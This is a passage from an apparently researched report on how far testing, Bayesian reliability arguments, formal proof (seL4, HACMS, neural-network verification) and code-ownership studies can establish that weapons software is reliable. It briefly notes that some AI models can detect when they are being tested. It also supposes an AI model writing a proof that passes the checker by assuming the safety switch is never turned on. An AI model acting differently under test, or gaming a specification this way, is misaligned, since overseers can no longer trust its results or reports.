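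Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

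### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a tester may believe after a long run without failure. If a tester begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t₀ failure-free hours the probability of at least t more is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a tester can be 99 percent sure that the next 10 hours will also be failure-free. The probability falls to 50 percent for another 1,000 hours and to 10 percent for another 9,000. For a 50 percent chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester must first observe a billion hours without a failure.

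Someone who has good reasons to trust the software before testing can claim more, but nearly all of the claim then rests on those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini considered a team that wants even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000. The team would essentially have to believe in the million hours before testing. In one simple form of their model, it must start with even odds of 999,000 hours without failure, and a failure-free test raises that figure to a million.

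A good record on earlier projects is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a company's method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and an assessor had no opinion of the method beforehand. The probability of success on the next project is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes it is 11/12, so the new product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its goal. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

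### Starting from partial evidence

Few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, which statisticians have developed since 2011, assessors state only what their evidence supports. They then calculate the least favourable result that any set of prior beliefs consistent with that statement could give.

Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident before testing that a program fails in at most one trial in 100,000, and needs 95 percent confidence that it fails in at most one in 10,000. In the least favourable case, a good program fails exactly once in 100,000 trials, and a bad one fails just over once in 10,000, which makes it as hard as possible to catch. After n successes the assessor's confidence is

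0.9(1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.9(1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.1(1 − 0.0001)^n].

An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence reaches 95 percent after about 8,300 trials, compared with 29,956 in the classical calculation. An assessor who starts with only 50 percent confidence would need about 32,700. The saving therefore depends on whether the initial 90 percent was justified.

Using a convenient assumption where evidence is missing can make a test look much stronger than it is. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered a claim that software has about a 99 percent chance of handling its next 46 demands. An assessor who makes the convenient assumption that all failure probabilities are equally likely needs 4,602 successes to support the claim. An assessor who only assigns probabilities to three broad ranges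 of failure probability, and assumes the worst within each, needs between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. Two longer-term claims also need 4,602 successes under the convenient assumption, but as many as 52,000 under the more cautious approach.

In August 2026 the same researchers examined what happens after a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. As long as it never fails, the assessor needs the same number of trials whether or not the log would distinguish the two kinds of failure.

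After one failure, it matters a great deal whether the log records what kind of failure it was. An assessor who assumes only that the monitor is imperfect must allow for a good monitor that never intervenes needlessly. One needless intervention rules out that good monitor, so the assessor's worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. If the log records only "failure", the same assessor can regain 95 percent confidence after a finite number of successes. This extra confidence comes only from the missing detail, which is why Salako and Muhammad warn that coarse records can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Assessors can avoid the drop to zero if they can justify a minimum probability for each kind of failure.

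Evidence for such starting beliefs can include independent test results, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems. Salako and Muhammad recommend using formal methods to turn experts' judgements into probabilities, and checking whether other defensible values would change the conclusion. Assessors of a weapon with no close predecessor have little of this evidence, so they have to rely more on tests.

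### Five assumptions that weapons strain

These calculations assume that testers draw their trials from the operational profile, that the trials are independent, that nobody changes the software, that someone can judge each result correctly, and that the enemy does not adapt.

Testers often cannot reproduce the mix of situations that a weapon will meet. DOT&E's *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)* for fiscal year 2024 called for a maximum-range shot as soon as the Pentagon could set up a long enough flight corridor in the continental United States. A year later the office was still asking for shots under GPS jamming with the latest software. Even a large number of trials can miss an important situation. If two missiles cross on the radar screen in one test in 10,000, a series of 299 tests has a 97 percent chance of including no such case, so it gives almost no information about salvos. Some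 AI models are harder still to test because they can detect that they are being tested.

Failures also come in clusters. A ship's radar may track badly for as long as a storm lasts, or one error may corrupt the program's state and cause several more. Suppose a program fails 1 percent of trials over the long run, but after each failure has a 99 percent chance of failing the next trial. Its failures come in runs that average 100 trials, with long stretches of passes between them. This program has a 96 percent chance of passing 299 consecutive trials. If its failures were independent, the chance would be 5 percent.

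Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may not be independent. They found that an assessor who doubts independence needs enough confidence before testing starts. Otherwise a long run of successes eventually lowers confidence in the system, since a program with clustered failures can also produce such runs. Testers can reduce the problem by spreading trials over different days, places and crews, though this makes each trial more expensive.

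Weapons software rarely stays the same for long. DOT&E expected the Precision Strike Missile's software to change between the Army's limited user test and its full operational test. Strictly, each change resets the count of successes to zero, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no upper limit on how much harm a bad repair can do. They also cited evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

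Judging whether a test succeeded can be harder than running it. If a ship launches a decoy and the incoming missile misses, the missile might have missed anyway. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem in cars. A safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The calculations in Salako and Muhammad's paper assume that analysts do this correctly. If scorers overlook half of all failures, 299 recorded successes support 98 percent reliability instead of 99.

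An enemy's ability to exploit flaws deliberately is the hardest of these problems to solve with statistics. Random tests measure how often a flaw appears when nobody is trying to trigger it. An opponent who learns that crossing missiles defeat the decoy program can send them every time, and more trials from the old profile would not help. Testers can hire experts to play the enemy, but if those experts find no weakness, that does not prove there is none.

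### Copies that fail together

Running many copies of the software at once saves time only if each copy receives different inputs. A thousand identical programs that process the same recorded attack will normally produce the same result a thousand times, so the runs count as one trial.

Spare computers protect against hardware failures but not against a flaw in software they all run. Hardware parts wear out or break at different times, so engineers can reasonably treat failures in separate, well-isolated computers as independent. If each of three computers has a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking during a mission, the chance that at least two break is about three in 100 million. But if all three run the same program and an input triggers a flaw in it, they all produce the same wrong answer, and a majority vote will not catch the error.

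Shared flaws also make a salvo less reliable. If each missile works 80 percent of the time and failures are independent, at least one of two missiles will work 96 percent of the time. Suppose instead that one engagement in ten triggers a software flaw that defeats every missile of that type, and independent faults bring each missile's overall reliability down to the same 80 percent. At least one of two missiles will then work only 89 percent of the time, and firing more missiles cannot raise this above 90 percent. Tests of single missiles would give the same success rate in both cases.

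Designers can have separate teams write different versions of the program, but they would still need to know how often the versions fail together. Butler and Finelli considered two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

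### Ways to need fewer live trials

Simulation allows many more trials. A computer can run 30,000 engagements overnight if each takes about a second, and if all of them succeed, the result would support 99.99 percent reliability in the simulated world. But if the simulation leaves out a situation that arises in 1 percent of real engagements and always defeats the weapon, true reliability cannot exceed 99 percent, however many simulated engagements succeed.

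Someone therefore has to check the simulation against reality. DOT&E lists the need for adequate, accredited simulations with well-understood limits among the top five challenges for US missile defence. Dark Eagle, the Army's long-range hypersonic weapon, has the same problem. It completed its first successful end-to-end flight in December 2024. DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* states that the Army is relying on the Navy's simulations, component tests and laboratory trials with real hardware to assess whether the missile can survive enemy defences. The Navy's early flight and sled tests had no realistic targets, so they did not directly test the weapon's destructive effect.

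A dozen live shots can be more useful for checking a simulation than for estimating reliability, because each flight produces thousands of measurements of position, speed and timing that engineers can compare with the simulation's predictions. Agreement in 12 flights is good evidence that the simulation is accurate in similar conditions, but weaker evidence that it is accurate for jamming or ranges that no flight included.

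Accelerated testing works when software acts rarely and testers can run each case quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to meet their one-in-a-billion goal if each test took a tenth of a second. It would take 1.14 million years for a program that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years for one that receives an input every hour, and only 16 days for one that receives an input every month. The method therefore does not suit flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, but it might suit a function that makes one simple decision per engagement. Butler and Finelli added that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and that checking the answer can take longer than running the program.

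Engineers can reasonably reuse test evidence after a patch if they can show that the patch did not make the software worse, which is easier to argue for a small change in an isolated module than for a new release of the whole program. After a failure, many would fix the fault, ignore the failure and restart the count. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result that counting both the earlier successes and the failure, and assuming that the repair changed nothing, is more cautious. With this method, one failure raises the number of trials needed to support the claim about the next 46 demands from 4,602 to 9,229 when all failure probabilities are equally likely beforehand. In one of the conservative versions, the number rises from 46,861 to 52,320.

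Many weapons do not need extreme reliability. The maker of the JASSM missile put its reliability at well over 80 percent when the Air Force was setting 90 percent as the future standard, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At the usual 95 percent confidence, testers could show 80 percent reliability with 14 straight successes and 90 percent with 29. The missile's 15 successes in 16 shots show 80 percent reliability with only 86 percent confidence, which a buyer might accept. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because the advanced technology that protects a crew from the enemy also brings more faults of its own. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at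 least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

Modest reliability is acceptable only for some kinds of failure. A commander can fire a second missile if the first is a dud, but cannot undo an attack on a friendly ship. If neither happens in 29 test shots, the same 10 percent upper limit applies to the rate of each. To show that the missile attacks a friendly ship less than once in 10,000 shots, testers would need 29,956 suitable trials without such an attack. Designers can make this easier by giving the safety decision to a small, separate mechanism that they can test quickly and often. British nuclear guidelines took a similar approach. They barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs more protection must get it from something else.

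## What mathematical proof and code analysis can establish

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification under stated assumptions. Unlike testing, it can cover every case, including those nobody would think to try. How much it helps depends on whether the specification includes what matters and whether the assumptions hold in the field.

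### A proof about a safety switch

Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) divides verification into four steps: model the program's surroundings, write the specification, model the program, and check the program against the specification. A launcher with a trigger and a safety switch is enough to illustrate all four steps.

The surroundings consist of an operator who may press the trigger or turn the safety switch on or off at any moment. The specification is that the program never fires while the switch is on. The program repeats a short cycle many times a second. If the operator presses the trigger while the switch is off, the program stores a request to fire and fires in the next cycle.

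Three yes/no values describe the start of any cycle: whether a request is stored, whether the operator is pressing the trigger, and whether the switch is on. They can combine in eight ways, and in two of them the program fires with the switch on. An operator can cause this by pressing the trigger and turning the switch on a fraction of a second later. A computer that checks all eight combinations will find this case, which a tester could easily miss.

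The programmers can repair the fault by checking the switch again just before firing:

fire = (request stored) and (switch off).

When the switch is on, the second condition is false, so the program does not fire, whatever the other values are. This holds in every cycle, so it holds for every sequence of actions of any length. It would still hold if the program had sixty more yes/no conditions, without anyone having to check the roughly 10^18 ways those conditions could combine, provided no other line of code could fire the launcher.

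Some properties depend on what the program has already done. Suppose a launcher holds six missiles, and the specification requires that the program never try to fire a seventh. To prove this, an engineer looks for a statement that stays true throughout, such as "missiles left plus missiles fired equals six". The statement is true at the start, and it remains true because each launch lowers one number by one and raises the other by one. If the program fires only when at least one missile is left, the number fired can never exceed six.

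The proof about the switch rests on several assumptions:

- The value in the program matches the real switch. A broken wire could make the program read "off" when the switch is on.
- The operator does not move the switch in the few milliseconds between the check and the launch.
- No other module changes these values or sends its own signal to the launcher.
- The compiler, which translates the programmers' text into machine instructions, and the processor both work correctly.
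- The software that checks the proof is itself correct.

Even if all of these hold, the repaired program can still kill someone. It keeps a stored request until it can fire. Suppose an operator presses the trigger and immediately turns the switch on. The next day a technician turns the switch off, and the missile leaves with nobody touching the trigger. The program has never fired with the switch on, so the proof is still valid. The engineers needed a second requirement, that the program fires only if the operator pressed the trigger in the previous cycle. A computer would find the fault quickly once someone had written that down, but someone has to think of it. (A program that never fires at all would also meet the original specification.)

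### How large the proved programs are

The best-known proof about a working program concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls how other programs share memory and the processor. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and its proof about 480,000. seL4's developers spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and nine more improving the tools.

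According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the first version of the proof, from 2009, covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C code, but not the code that starts the machine or 600 lines of assembly code. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the group's later proof that the machine instructions match the C code, which removed the compiler from the list of assumptions. The seL4 project still runs tests, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

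Fisher and colleagues compared seL4 with other verified programs, including these:

| Program | Lines of code and proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, a microkernel | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 |
| CompCert, a compiler | 42,000 together | 3 |
| FSCQ, a file system | 24,000 together | under 5 |
| certiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one computer | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 |
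| RockSalt, which confines untrusted browser code | 100 of code, 10,000 of proof | under 2 |

At seL4's rate of 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, a proof for the F-35's 9.5 million on-board lines would take more than 10,000 person-years. The real figure could be very different, since the rates in the table vary widely and a fighter's modules may be harder to separate. But the estimate explains why Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify everything. They recommend proving correct the parts that protect the rest of the system, and writing the code and its proof together, because proving a finished program is harder.

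Engineers can check much larger programs if they accept weaker guarantees. Facebook's Infer, an automatic analyser, processes millions of lines and checks a typical change in under ten minutes. It looks only for a few kinds of error, such as using a reference that points to nothing, so it could not establish whether a launcher responds correctly to its safety switch.

### The HACMS hacking trials

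DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) in 2012 to find out whether proof could protect real vehicles from hackers. A team of professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with full access to the source code. They took over a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, and crashed the operator's computer.

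Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved only that the code was free of the memory errors hackers commonly exploit, would discard any message without valid credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The hackers got another six weeks and failed to break in.

In the next, harder trial, the researchers added an unverified camera program and used seL4 to separate it from the flight-critical code. They gave the hackers full control of the camera program's part of the computer. The hackers destroyed the camera program in mid-flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. Boeing engineers arranged the software of the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, in a similar way. The hackers could not break out of their part of its computer either, and the safety pilot noticed no difference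 in how the helicopter handled.

The comparison with the original quadcopter is informative but does not isolate the effect of proof, because the researchers also replaced the processor, reorganised the software and added security where there had been none. The seL4 trial is better evidence, because the hackers started inside the computer and had to get past the proved separation. The rules excluded physical access to the vehicles, and the researchers assumed that the hardware was correct.

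The final assessment was more mixed than DARPA's publicity suggests. Draper Laboratory, which led the hacking team, reported that the vehicles had unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack but still had vulnerabilities. One aircraft could leave the area that its software was supposed to keep it in. The team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the specification used a poor model of how fast the vehicle could brake. These failures are of the same type as the stored launch request. In other cases, people who were not experts in the tools believed they had guarantees that the tools did not provide.

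DARPA has been trying since 2025 to get the rest of the Pentagon to use these methods. *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reports that Kathleen Fisher, by then director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said defence officials had developed "learned helplessness" about software flaws. Some tools had reached established weapons programmes, but adoption was limited. Years earlier, Congress had directed the Pentagon to study the HACMS tools, in a defence act that Fisher cites in *Formal Methods at Scale*.

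The Air Force plans to use formal methods in its MQ-9 Reaper drone programme, according to UAS Vision's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. Proof can remove the errors that a specification rules out, but engineers still have to find the errors in the specification and in the code around the proved part. The argument, in the Air & Space Forces Magazine article of the same title, that a somewhat larger investment at the start practically eliminates debugging therefore seems too optimistic.

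### Where the bugs in verified systems were

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems that had machine-checked proofs. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of data consistent across several computers. The researchers spent more than eight months reading and testing them.

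Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. The researchers searched specifically for bugs in the proved protocols and found none.

A Verdi server crashed even though its proof was correct. Its programmers had assumed that a single read from the network would always return a client's whole request, but networks may deliver a message in pieces. When one did, the server tried to interpret an incomplete request. In a warship, the same mistake could turn part of a radar message into a false position, even if the proved code that uses the position has no errors.

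Two of the tool bugs were more troubling because they could lead the tools to accept an incorrect program as proved. One appeared when the operating system interrupted the verification software at the wrong moment.

Fonseca and colleagues acknowledged that three prototypes are a small sample, and they could not know how many bugs they missed. But tests of CompCert showed a similar pattern. In 2011, John Regehr's team reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, found using randomly generated programs. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. After six years of computing time, the team had found no mistranslations in CompCert's proved middle stages, though it had found them in every other compiler it tested.

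The faulty connecting parts in the three systems typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so testers know where to concentrate. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for those parts that can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### The Chinook's engine software

Code analysis can also show that there is no good reason to trust a program. In 1993 the Royal Air Force was introducing the Chinook Mark 2, an upgraded helicopter in which a computer controlled fuel flow to both engines. Pilots could not override the computer, and the backup channel also relied on software. Boeing had warned that any malfunction or design error could be catastrophic.

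Engineers at Boscombe Down, the defence ministry's aircraft test establishment, asked for a static analysis, in which analysts examine code without running it. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) reproduces their memo of September 30, 1993. The analysts stopped after covering only 17 percent of the code because they were finding so many anomalies. They had counted 21 in category one, the more serious, and 153 in category two. The memo's author thought that one in the first category and three to five in the second would have been more reasonable. The program also relied on an undocumented feature of its processor, which the author called "positively dangerous". The company that wrote the software maintained that the code behaved correctly.

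Testing could not make up for this. All versions together had run for almost 100,000 hours, but the current version had run for fewer than 100 relevant hours. Even 100 hours without a failure would show only, at 95 percent confidence, that the software failed less than about once in 33 hours. The author considered that figure more than 100,000 times too small. Boscombe Down could not recommend releasing the helicopter with this software and urged the ministry to have the software rewritten.

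The ministry released the helicopter anyway in November 1993, with restrictions such as requiring crews to land as soon as possible if an engine switched to its backup mode. On June 2, 1994, a Mark 2 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, and all 29 people on board died.

Nobody has shown that the software caused the crash. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) reports that the technical investigation indicated both engines were working normally at the time. The investigation found no sign of a malfunction that could have contributed, except possibly a fault in the radar altimeter. The ministry told Parliament that a fault code stored in one engine computer recorded a "soft fault" that could not affect safe operation (Hansard, 2001).

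Nobody has ruled out the software either. The helicopter carried no voice or flight data recorder, and fire damaged most of the wreckage. The lead technical investigator could not confirm that the aircraft had been working properly before impact. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the most probable cause was that the crew chose too slow a climb, but two senior officers went further and found both pilots grossly negligent. Philip and colleagues recommended setting that finding aside, because RAF rules allowed such a finding only when there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever".

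When the defence secretary presented the review, he said that the exact cause would never be established and that the Chinook had since had an excellent safety record (Parallel Parliament, *Mull of Kintyre Review*, 2011). That record is weak evidence about the 1993 software, because the manufacturer produced an updated version before the helicopter received its full release in 1998. In September 2026, families of the dead were still asking for an independent, judge-led review while the ministry conducted its own (Baker, *Chinook families urge Labour MPs at party conference to press PM*, 2026).

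The engineers had found that the software was too poorly built for anyone to verify, and that any change would mean checking all of it again. Their warning was justified whatever caused the crash, because they had not predicted a particular failure.

### What a proof about a neural network states

Engineers can prove some properties of a learned component, even though inspecting the numbers inside it does not explain its behaviour. In many neural networks, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative.

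Suppose a tiny network judges whether an object is a missile from its speed s and size z, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two units:

a = max(0, 2s − z) and b = max(0, z − s).

The program reports a missile when a − b is greater than 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that it does so for every object with a speed s of at least 0.8 and a size z of at most 0.5. For these objects, 2s − z is at least 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so a is at least 1.1. Since z − s is at most −0.3, b is zero. The score a − b is therefore always at least 1.1, and this short proof covers infinitely many inputs.

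The main difficulty is size. Each unit is either active or at zero, so 300 units have up to 2^300 patterns of activity, or about 2 × 10^90. Verification tools therefore have to rule out large groups of patterns at once.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University did this for 45 experimental networks of that size, built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network took in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scored five pieces of advice, such as "turn strongly left". One property they checked was that a network would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close ahead and approaching. They proved some properties and found inputs that violated others.

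Since then, tools have handled far larger networks, but usually to check narrower properties. In 2022 an annual competition for these tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers. The tools had to determine whether small changes to the pixels of a particular picture could change the network's answer. A proof that they cannot covers only small changes to that one picture, and moving the camera by a metre may change the pixels by far more. Such a proof also does not show that the original answer was right.

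ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can specify when its advice is clearly wrong. They can't write a similar specification for identifying civilians in camera images, because an image is a grid of brightness values and no known formula separates the grids that show civilians from those that show soldiers. Clothes, posture, distance, smoke and camera angle can all change the image without changing whether the person is a civilian.

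Being a civilian is also a legal status, and it may not be visible, since a farmer may carry a rifle and a soldier may wear ordinary clothes. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, so the right decision can depend on what a person is doing and why. Engineers can measure how often a classifier agrees with human labels, but that is a test result and is only as good as the labels.

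Engineers can still prove properties of the ordinary code around the classifier. They could prove that the weapon never fires outside a marked area, or never fires when the classifier's "civilian" score is above 1 percent. The HACMS researchers used the same approach when they added a verified monitor that overrode other software to keep an aircraft inside its permitted zone. Such a proof holds however badly the classifier performs, but it cannot protect a civilian inside the area to whom the classifier gives a "civilian" score of zero.

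### Parnas's objections and proofs written by AI

In 1985, Parnas argued against relying on proof for missile defence. He objected that people had proved only small programs, that nobody had a specification for the missile shield, and that any specification might be wrong or incomplete. He distrusted long proofs that only their authors had read. He thought the most practical techniques did not work for modules that run at the same time, and he knew of no way to prove that a program would still work after unknown damage to its hardware.

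The objection about unread proofs is much weaker now that a computer checks each step, because nobody has to read 480,000 lines to know that they follow from one another. Machine checking matters even more now that AI systems write long proofs. An AI model may produce many wrong steps, but the checker rejects them, so the finished proof does not depend on trusting the model. Some risk remains in the checking tools, where Fonseca and colleagues found two bugs.

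Size is becoming less of an obstacle too. Proving seL4 correct took more than five times as much work as designing and writing it, and AI can take over much of that work. AI could also make proofs easier to maintain. Boscombe Down thought the Chinook software impractical to maintain partly because every change would require a complete recheck. If an AI model can repair a proof overnight, rechecking would take much less work. A program with millions of lines written without proof in mind would still be difficult to prove correct, because someone would first have to work out what each part is supposed to do.

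The objection about simultaneous modules is only partly right. Fonseca and colleagues studied three systems that each coordinate several computers at once, and found no errors in the proved protocols. Those protocols also tolerate some failures, such as a computer stopping. But a proof covers only the kinds of failure included in its assumptions, and battle damage may cause other kinds. HACMS avoided this problem by assuming that the hardware worked correctly.

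Parnas's point about specifications is as strong as it was in 1985. An AI model asked to prove that a launcher never fires with its safety switch on might add the assumption that nobody ever turns the switch on. The checker would accept the proof, even though it shows nothing about what the launcher does when the switch is on. People therefore have to read the specification and the assumptions closely, even if they never look at the proof. These are much shorter than the proof but can still be long. Fisher and colleagues noted that nobody can state concisely what it means for a microkernel to be correct.

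The code that runs must also match what was proved. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, examined programs based on Raft, a method for keeping computers in agreement that has a formal specification. It argued that such programs are only as sound as the assumptions of the people or AI models that write them. A proof about the program itself, as with seL4, shows that the code matches its specification, which a proof about the design alone cannot do.

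If an AI model supplied a machine-checked proof along with its code, human reviewers could spend less time looking for coding errors and more time checking whether the requirements are right. For the launcher, a reviewer would have to ask what happens to a stored request when the operator turns the switch on.

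## Measurements of team size, defects and independently written versions

Lin and colleagues reasoned that a large program is hard to predict because many people write it and none of them knows all of it. If that is a serious problem in practice, code with many authors should fail more often than code with few. Researchers can check this in civilian software, where teams record who changed each file and when. They can also check whether separate authors make the same mistakes, which matters to designers who want independently written programs to back each other up.

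### Authors and failures in Windows

*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) studied Windows Vista, which several thousand engineers had worked on. Vista had more than 50 million lines of code, about twice as many as the F-35 and its ground systems. The study recorded the failures in each of Vista's 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up the system, during the first six months after release.

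They calculated eight organisational measures for each binary. Three were counts: how many current engineers had changed it, how many former engineers had changed it, and how many times it had been edited. The other five described how widely the work was spread across the company, for example how many departments had each made more than 10 percent of the edits.

They fitted a formula to a random two-thirds of the binaries, used it to predict which of the others would be failure-prone, and repeated this 50 times. On average, 87 percent of the binaries they flagged were failure-prone, and they caught 84 percent of the failure-prone ones. Formulas based on complexity, test coverage or bugs found before release did worse. The next best formula, based on how much the code had changed, scored 79 and 80 percent on those two measures.

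Organisational measures are therefore useful warning signs, but they do not show that having many engineers work on a binary causes failures. A large, frequently edited binary attracts more engineers and also has more places for bugs. Nagappan and colleagues compared separate formulas and did not test whether binaries with more engineers failed more often than others of the same size. The number of edits was one of their eight organisational measures, so some of their success may reflect how often each binary was edited. In *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors*, a later study of Vista, Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues predicted defects even better by identifying binaries that engineers had changed repeatedly in a short time.

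Physical distance between programmers seems to matter little. In *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) found a negligible difference in failures between Windows Vista components written in one place and those written by distributed teams.

### Separating authors from size

Christian Bird's group dealt with size more directly in a 2011 study of Vista and Windows 7. They defined a minor contributor as anyone who had made less than 5 percent of the changes to a binary. Wilson (2011) reproduces the study's correlations between failures and several measures in a review also titled *Don't Touch My Code!* A correlation of 1 means two measures always rise together, and 0 means they show no such pattern.

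| Measure of each binary | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| All contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Top contributor's share of changes | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Lines of code | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The last column is low partly because many Windows 7 binaries had no reported failures yet.

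For Vista after release, size predicted failures almost as well as the number of minor contributors did. Statisticians can estimate how much of a correlation would remain among binaries of equal size. If a is the number of minor contributors, f is failures and s is size, the corrected correlation is

(r_af − r_as × r_sf) / √[(1 − r_as²)(1 − r_sf²)].

The table gives 0.70 for r_af and 0.69 for r_sf. If r_as, the correlation between contributors and size, were 0.8, correcting for size would reduce r_af from a strong 0.70 to a modest 0.34.

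Bird's group used regression to make a similar correction. They first predicted failures from size, complexity and the amount of change, then added the measures of authorship and tested whether the predictions improved. Binaries with more minor contributors still had more failures, both before and after release, in both versions of Windows.

This is better evidence than the 2008 study, though cause and effect could still run the other way, since engineers from elsewhere come in to fix a troublesome binary. The correction, which compares binaries with equal amounts of change, would also hide part of the harm if extra authors cause bugs by making more changes.

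### Vulnerabilities in Linux

Meneely and Williams (2009) studied the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a security vulnerability as files changed by fewer. They were testing the idea, held by some advocates of open-source software, that having many authors makes code safer. Eric Raymond put it as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

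Meneely (2011), in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, extended the work with newer data. Over 16 months, 557 developers changed 10,454 kernel files, and 284 of those files later needed a security fix. Meneely also examined the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, more developers on average had changed the vulnerable files than the other files, and files changed by six or more developers were more likely to be vulnerable.

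The vulnerable files had also been changed more often. This comparison examined each measure on its own, so it cannot separate the effect of many developers from that of frequent changes or file size. People may also search harder for flaws in important files, which tend to have more developers.

### Replications that failed

In *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (2014), Foucault, Falleri and Blanc repeated the Windows ownership study on seven open-source Java programs and found a much weaker pattern. In one part of the Eclipse programming tool, the correlation between minor contributors and faults fell from 0.77 to 0.47 after they corrected for size. In most cases size predicted faults better than authorship did. They concluded that the Windows result does not generalise.

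They also reported no relationship after correcting for size. This slightly overstates the result, because they counted only correlations above 0.5. In one of their four analyses, the number of developers still had a statistically significant correlation with faults in five of the seven programs, ranging from 0.19 to 0.41.

Koana, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams*, repeated the test on nine projects at Brightsquid, a healthcare software company. The correlation between bugs and minor contributors averaged only 0.17. They reported no strong link between bugs and the total number of developers, but the average correlation in their table is 0.69. Adding the number of developers to a formula based on size, complexity and change raised the share of variation in bugs it explained from 58 to 66 percent. More than half of this gain came from one project with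 two developers.

Differences in how teams work may explain some of the disagreement. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found a link between ownership and quality in Vista, Eclipse and Firefox, strongest in Vista and weakest in Firefox. Most of this research is also hard to recheck, because only three of the 79 ownership studies that Koana and colleagues reviewed shared both their code and their data.

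Having many authors is probably a modest risk in itself, and more useful for deciding where to test than for predicting how reliable a whole program will be. Bird's group recommended closer review of changes by minor contributors, which takes little effort and is reasonable even if the effect is small.

### Twenty-seven versions of one missile-defence program

Having many programmers could be an advantage if they wrote the same program separately. In N-version programming, several teams write versions from one specification, computers run every version on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. Its advocates assumed that the versions would fail independently, as the hardware of spare computers largely does.

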